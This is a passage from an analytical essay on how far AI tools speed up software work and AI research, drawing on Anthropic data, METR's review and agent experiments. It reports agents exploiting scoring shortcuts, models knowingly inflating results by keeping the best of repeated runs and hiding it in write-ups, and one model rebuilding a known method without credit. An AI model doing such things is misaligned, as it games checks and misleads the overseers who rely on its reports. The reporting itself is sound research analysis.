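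Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem to raise output. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two non-AI products. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, though Docker itself may have caused some of that rise. Busy periods could therefore account for only a small part of the gain in commits. The release figure is less reliable because it covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, and because two of the three agent products had almost no effect on releases.

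The study also provides some of the best evidence that better models lead to more work, which is the link between steps 1 and 2. Among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits held fairly steady for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If practice were the main cause, the rise would probably have been gradual. Early users of autocomplete, where the underlying model did not change, showed no such increase. At the company that He and colleagues studied, new models arrived just as everybody was using AI more, so the researchers could not separate the two causes.

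Why does so little of the additional code reach a release? Each stage needs something besides the output of the stage before. Someone has to decide whether a change is right, fit it together with other people's changes, test the whole and judge that it is ready. Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and people put no more effort than before into the next stage, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

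(0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With autocomplete, developers changed 3.3 times as many lines. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.5 times as many files and 1.3 times as many commits, close to what the researchers observed. Under the formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. But agents that work while the developer watches raised files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, and agents that work alone did the same for pull requests, presumably because they help with those stages directly. The bottleneck moves as the tools improve, so the drop from 180% to 30% is specific to the tools of 2025.

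The gain shrinks again between the release of software and its use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the apps launched in a given month together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier groups had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The number of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also increased, but total downloads did not.

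The additional apps may be bad, or they may be good but have trouble getting noticed because people have limited time to try new software. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. Their figures also leave out software that businesses buy or write for themselves, where a programmer's work can be valuable without any downloads.

### Does AI research lose as much along the way?

Research code at an AI company belongs to that last category. A researcher who wants to test a new training method writes some code, trains a small model and gets a score. If the score improves, the company can use the method in its next model without marketing it or waiting for strangers to discover it, so the drop from releases to downloads has no close equivalent. Much experimental code is also new and short-lived, and the gains He and colleagues measured were largest in newer code. The 30% rise in releases and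 especially the flat downloads are therefore poor forecasts for AI research.

Some of the shrinkage should still carry over to research. An automatic score saves the researcher from judging the result by eye, but a bug can produce a good score, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Easier coding also tempts people to run experiments they would once have skipped. If a team triples its experiments by working further down its list of ideas, the added experiments will on average be less promising, so useful discoveries will less than triple. These experiments resemble the dashboards in the earlier example, except that each one also uses scarce chips. Computing power and the choice of experiments are therefore more likely to limit the gain in research than a shortage of users is.

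Companies also have to maintain the large shared systems they train models on, and the experience of ordinary software firms is a better guide to that work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed traces of it. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in general in early 2024. Lighter review removes a bottleneck, but any errors that get through will delay work later, when they spoil an experiment or crash a training run.

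The gap between believed and measured productivity is also likely to exist among AI researchers because, like other programmers, they choose new tasks when AI makes them easier. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, while the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

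## Records and surveys from inside AI companies

AI companies can best test step 3, that coding gains speed up AI research, because they can see how their researchers use AI and how quickly their models improve. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which published figures on its staff in June 2026 and let METR study its internal data from August to October.

### Eight times as much code

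The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic reported that by the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity over quality. Demirer and colleagues found that little of such a rise reaches a release. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code, though Claude may use more lines than a person would for the same job. Still, an eightfold rise would be odd if AI saved no time. In one of METR's *Notes* (2026), Kwa infers from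 the rise that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic get done.

The share of merged code that Claude writes, above 80% in May, is a weaker guide to speed. An engineer might have Claude write all her code and finish no earlier, because she spends the time reading it. If anything, the published share is too low, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from tools that generate code automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

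Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes what an employee asked for without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. This comes closer to measuring useful work, but Claude also judges each session, and employees may have learned which problems to keep for themselves.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. The four years are therefore a poor measure of the gain, because nobody at Anthropic would have thought the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time.

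### What the researchers believe

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, so the answers should have excluded work like the 800 fixes. If people answered the question as asked, the fourfold figure is the uplift on old tasks, which METR expects to be the lowest of the three kinds of uplift.

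Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower than the fourfold gain its researchers reported, and it suspects that many respondents gave little thought to the wording or to their own biases. METR's survey of technical workers gives some idea of how much lower. Those workers reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same ratio applied to Anthropic's researchers, a reported fourfold gain would correspond to a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times.

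The poll was at least better than the survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that argument rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but only because other evidence had since shown that the model could not do research in important fields by itself.

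METR's more general criticism, which matters more for step 3, was that Anthropic's argument covered full automation but not the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research while people still did part of it.

The March poll was eight times as large, and respondents had to give a number. But they still had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and the programmers in METR's first trial were very bad at this.

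### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if the researchers were right, Anthropic's models would not improve four times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but sped up AI progress by only 15% to 20%. Engineering is only part of the human work that goes into finding better algorithms, and researchers also need chips for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from training on more chips and buying more data.

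The same reasoning shows what a fourfold gain would imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments contribute about equally to better algorithms. In her simple model, multiplying the work by *L* without adding chips makes algorithms improve √*L* times as fast. If better algorithms account for a share *a* of progress, the overall pace, relative to the old one, is

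(1 − *a*) + *a*√*L*

When *L* is 4, algorithms improve twice as fast, and overall progress is 1.6 times as fast as before if *a* is 0.6 and 1.8 times as fast if *a* is 0.8.

A change that large should show up in the models within months, but there was little sign of it in the spring. Epoch AI's April analysis found no clear sign of further acceleration after 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The poll therefore looked too optimistic, unless the gain was very recent or applied to a small part of the work, or Anthropic was making progress that outsiders could not see.

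### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had lost some confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the size of METR's team as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures for the computing power used in many parts of training. METR also saw headcounts, surveys,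 spending on AI agents, and records crediting advances to particular people. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speed-up helped with the analysis.

Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The answer would have helped with step 5, whether safety work can keep pace.

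METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### What "twice as fast" means

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Suppose a company's best model scores 130 on such an index in October 2024, 140 a year later and 160 a year after that. The score rises by 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, so the company is improving its models twice as fast in the second year as in the first. The newest model's score is only 14% higher than the previous one's, and the model isn't twice as good in any obvious sense.

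The practical effect depends on how much capability each point represents. On Epoch AI's index, a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the same were true of the invented index, a gain of 10 points would make the horizon four times as long, and a gain of 20 points would make it 16 times as long. After one year at the doubled pace, the company would have the model it would otherwise have built a year later.

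At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, a company gains less than four extra months of progress in a year, which safety researchers might barely notice. At the high end, three times the old pace, it gains two extra years.

The estimate also depends on which models go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, as reported with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
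| Anthropic's models, including newer unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same benchmarks under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The unreleased models account for much of the difference between this picture and the one from the spring. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three of them, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that, with these later models included, one can no longer argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, an argument the released models alone could have supported.

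### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the index to rise faster after October 2025. Companies improve their models partly by training them with more computing power each year, but steady growth in computing power should produce steady progress. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year before and after that date, the increase would explain why the index kept rising but not why it rose faster. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's check because they don't have the company's figures.

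Ruling out training compute still leaves several explanations that do not involve AI. Anthropic might have hired better people, used more chips for experiments, or had a few good ideas in quick succession. METR thinks such factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

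In the invented example, the company went from 10 points a year to 20. If AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, the company would gain 12 points a year without it, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. This makes Anthropic's statement in August easier to reconcile with METR's finding, because a company can improve its models twice as fast as before even though AI has not doubled the speed of its research. METR nonetheless found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

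Mythos Preview shows why it is hard to tell how much progress to credit to AI. Anthropic announced the model two months after releasing Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that it was more than eight months of normal progress ahead of Opus 4.6, and quotes Anthropic as saying that these advances came without significant help from AI. METR estimates that Anthropic made about 11 months of extra progress over the whole year. If the two calculations are comparable, which is far from certain, more than half of the extra progress came in one jump that AI did little to cause.

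That would not contradict METR, because its 80% refers to the pace in October, not the whole year. The claim is that people started much of the acceleration and AI is now sustaining it. But if so, the case for AI's contribution depends heavily on the last few months of data.

METR's public evidence for AI's contribution to research comes mostly from AI company employees. They said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it cannot yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model. Some described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR found the employees' survey answers consistent with a doubled pace of research, but hard to interpret.

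Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, uses a different kind of check, working backwards from the doubled pace. To double overall progress through better algorithms alone, a company would have to improve its algorithms roughly two to three times as fast. In her simple model, this takes four to nine times as much research work. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten times. She finds this surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October.

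The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra says the true requirement could be substantially higher or lower than ten, so an answer of six or 20 might also have seemed to fit. The staff answered the polls with little effort, and their figure was double what they had reported a few months earlier. In the formula above, a twelvefold gain in research work would make overall progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, well above the measured 1.9. The difference could be due to ideas getting harder to find, as Cotra suggests, or to exaggeration.

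### A fast year or a slow baseline?

A measure of acceleration compares a recent rate of improvement with an earlier one, so an unusually slow start would make the acceleration look larger. METR lists this as one way its estimate might be wrong. The estimate falls from 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, which shows how much the starting rate could matter. If Anthropic's earlier rate had been 36% higher, that alone would have reduced the 1.9 to 1.4.

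METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did, which would make its own record the better guide.

METR compares Anthropic's recent pace with a period when the industry as a whole was already progressing fast. Epoch AI dates the general speed-up in AI progress to April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins. But reasoning models seem to have driven much of that speed-up, and Anthropic released its first in February 2025, five months after OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's later progress could therefore be catching up with techniques that other companies already used, although this would not easily explain why it was still improving so quickly in October 2026.

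The index is also limited because it consists mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and scores on many of its benchmarks are close to the maximum. METR is unsure how far its finding applies to broader and less well-defined work, including much of research.

METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it saw had recently risen further, and a rise in the past few months would barely affect an average over a year. The index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. METR's estimate for October also would not include the effect of automating more research later.

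The weak form of step 3 is fairly well supported. Several kinds of evidence suggest that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and none of the objections makes it likely that the effect is zero. Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress is much less certain.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR could say only that the redactions existed and which of its conclusions depended on the redacted material. It wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

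Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

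McCandlish's argument is partly reasonable. If a particular method of using agents has doubled a company's rate of progress, publishing it would spread the acceleration that METR is worried about. But that doesn't seem to justify hiding every figure METR relied on, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a dangerous secret or a commercial one.

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, and that members of its team still disagreed. The evidence did persuade most of the team that the pace had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz is less cautious than METR and reads the report as implying that the redacted evidence must be stronger than what METR published.

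How far to trust METR's judgement depends partly on its ties to AI companies and on what it expected beforehand. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Anthropic supplied the AI use for the project free of charge. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. However, it had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends so much on computing power, and it changed its mind after seeing the data.

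Anthropic had an interest in the result. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its models are improving faster. Its chief executive was also campaigning for the industry to slow down, which is easier to justify if progress is accelerating. However, a company trying to exaggerate the acceleration is unlikely to have published the August report, which METR thought understated it.

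The redactions weaken step 4, the claim that the speed-up will last or grow, more than any other step. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, or chips for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. If reliable, this would be one of the most important findings in the report. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Because the analysis is redacted, outside researchers cannot check it for mistakes.

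### OpenAI and Google

METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented, and outsiders have no comparable access to data from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI has said that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. It has also published its agents' success rates on real research tasks, but neither the goal nor the success rates show how much faster its research has become. The speedup also depends on how quickly people can spot the agents' failures and how long they would have taken to do the tasks themselves.

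Google's figures on staff use of agents do not show this for Google either. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that Google DeepMind gained much less from AI than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and machine-learning research. It adds that Google's researchers may have been using Anthropic's models, which could make their gain substantially larger. The guess dates from when engineers at the leading company worked only about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it, so it may no longer hold.

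Whether the whole industry has sped up matters to any proposal to slow it down. The best available figure is METR's estimate of 1.4 times for models from all developers, including Anthropic.

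## Experiments in which AI agents do AI research

Surveys and company records mostly describe people working with AI, so they provide little evidence of how much research an agent could do alone. Research involves choosing an experiment and then running it, and coding skill helps mainly with running it. The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. This expectation is hard to check when an agent picks its own question and others see only the finished paper. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that a weak paper may then reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. Experiments that fix the question in advance make it easier to separate the quality of the idea from the quality of the execution.

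### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, aiming to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

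This does not mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast, because the result depends on how much waste the original program contains. Suppose a program takes 52 minutes, of which 51 are avoidable. An agent that removes all the waste makes it 52 times as fast. If engineers had already removed 50 of those minutes, the same agent would produce the same final program but only double its speed. Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing have presumably removed most of the easy waste already. Anthropic itself says that comparing models with each other and with a person is more informative than the number.

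METR tried a similar task with a program that people had already optimised. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models the March 2026 version and up to $10,000 per run. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. METR roughly estimates that a person needs 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1%. The Decoder does not name Mythos Preview among the models, but the more optimised starting point probably explains most of the gap between 1.5% and 52-fold. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 1% gain is still worth $1 million.

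Agents are also getting better at the messier tasks that researchers give them in practice. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026.

### An open problem with an automatic score

In the study behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents had to come up with the experiments as well as run them. The problem was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the larger model would do as well as if all the labels had been correct. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

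share of gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *c* is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and *c* is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The agents proposed methods, tested them and shared their findings on a forum. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents worked about seven times as many hours, but probably at a similar cost. The agents cost about $18,000, and the researchers' time would have cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour, the rate paid in a later study in the same programme.

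People chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without the starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. The problem also suited the agents unusually well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that each training run took less than two hours and that the agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring.

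The agents' best method, which they had developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best worked in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their set-up explains the small gain, because they tested only one idea and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

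Some agents also exploited the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code worked, but it ran the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, which would otherwise have looked like discoveries.

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success with transfer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, each measured by several benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise.

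Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. In a more informative comparison, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. So agents may not need a person to choose their direction once someone has defined the problem and how to score it. But the agents read the human-written literature first, so they still had human ideas to draw on.

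### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a project, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic looked through its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

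Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview's own figure was close to 20%, detours would have to make up more than about two thirds of such decisions for the judge to prefer its suggestions more than half the time. With an equal mix of detours and strong choices, the judge would prefer them 42% of the time.

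A researcher who gets stuck could still benefit from asking Claude, but an agent working alone would replace most of the researcher's good decisions with worse ones. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents' judgement over whole projects. They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised or looked up the answers. One question was whether developers could measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when changes in the data had made a model for analysing tables less accurate. An agent running on Claude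 Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for chips. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' engineering was much better. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

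The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and soon abandoned them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

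Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failings, so the software is unlikely to explain them. But two projects are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Leading conferences reject most papers by people too, though these two were not close to acceptance. One grader objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that none could work, which is a mistake in reasoning rather than a matter of taste.

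### Inventing a training method

A poor paper can contain a useful discovery, so it makes sense to test for discoveries directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

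If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of the human gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the result may understate the abilities of the models Anthropic's own staff can use.

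Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeated runs in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating in their experiments, perhaps because their agents had no single number to beat.

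Epoch AI later tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably encountered SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

SDPO was a hard standard to match because it is a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. The agents could not reliably match a good human discovery. But Epoch AI did not report giving human researchers the same task and chips, so the result does not show that the agents did worse than a typical researcher would have.

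### Original ideas or many experiments?

Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude does well. If so, AI could speed up progress a great deal without good research taste. Anthropic also suggests that quantity might make up for taste, because agents can easily try many ideas that a good researcher would never need to try. In his newsletter, Import AI, Clark accepts that there is little evidence of AI contributing paradigm-shifting insights, but he thinks better engineering alone would still change a lot.

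Some of Kirgis's co-authors take the other side in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect fast progress on tasks where a computer can check success, such as making existing systems more efficient. They doubt that this progress will lead to broad self-improvement, partly because of Amdahl's law.

The best evidence for Anthropic's view is the 97% result and the finding that human ideas did not help the agents in the follow-up. The rejected papers and the models' poor performance against researchers' good decisions favour the sceptics. An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives each side some support. His agents improved a small training program mainly by adjusting its settings. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, he called the adjustments real but not yet ground-breaking research, and found the agents "cagey" about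 open-ended ideas.

However, several of the failures occurred because the agents could not tell whether an experiment had settled anything, which had little to do with original ideas. Kirgis's agents began with good hypotheses but tested them badly, and the method that Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match was not new to them. A strategy of running many experiments also depends on judging the results correctly. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 20 work, and their tests wrongly approve 5% of the rest. They will report 49 false discoveries and at most 20 real ones. If the false discoveries were due to chance, repeating the tests would remove most of them but would take more chip time. Repetition would not help if an agent had found a flaw in the scoring, because the repeated test would have the same flaw.

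Agents have done best when each attempt required few resources, a computer could score it, and people had not already found most of the improvements. Some work at AI companies fits this description. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier progress depends on such work, and no one else outside the companies knows either.

Newer models may do better, since these experiments mostly used models that their makers have since replaced. The rise from 51% to 64% on Anthropic's detours took only about five months. But the newest models still fall short on some work that requires judgement. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, which include planning research projects, and the leaders averaged 65% in October, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In November, none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees,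 according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Agents' reliance on a clear score also matters for step 5, because safety is harder to measure than capability. Chen and colleagues show that agents can help with safety failures that benchmarks already measure, but a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour might pass those benchmarks.

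## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

An agent that runs experiments well but judges them badly speeds up only part of research. The overall speed-up depends on how far the faster parts can make up for the slower ones, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Step 4, the claim that the speed-up will last or grow, is about the future, so much of the argument over it relies on economic models. The models are simple and nobody knows several of their key numbers, but they make it much clearer what people disagree about.

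### Cheap code and scarce judgement

Amdahl's law is a pessimistic starting point. It implies that a researcher who spends half her time coding can at most double her speed, however quickly AI writes the code.

The law assumes that she needs code and other work in fixed proportions, but she could replace some of the other work with code. Instead of thinking for a day about which of three designs is the most promising, she could have agents build all three and compare the results. Economists call the ease of such swaps the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code gets 1% cheaper relative to other work and researchers respond by using 2% more code relative to other work, σ is 2. If σ is 0, the proportions never change, and extra code is useless without more of the other work.

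As before, let *f* be the share of time that went into coding before AI, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes it. If the researcher divides her time sensibly, her uplift is

(*f* × *s*^(σ−1) + 1 − *f*)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes *s*^*f*. For the researcher in the example, tenfold faster coding gives an uplift of 1.8 if σ is 0, 3.2 if σ is 1 and 5.5 if σ is 2. Two people who agree on how much AI speeds up coding can therefore differ by a factor of three on how much it speeds up research.

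### Inferring uplift from eight times as much code

Nobody has a reliable figure for σ in AI research, but Kwa's method of estimating uplift hardly depends on it because it starts from how much code people write, which has risen eightfold at Anthropic, rather than how fast they write it. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

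| σ | Coding speed-up that would explain eight times the code | Share of time that goes into coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
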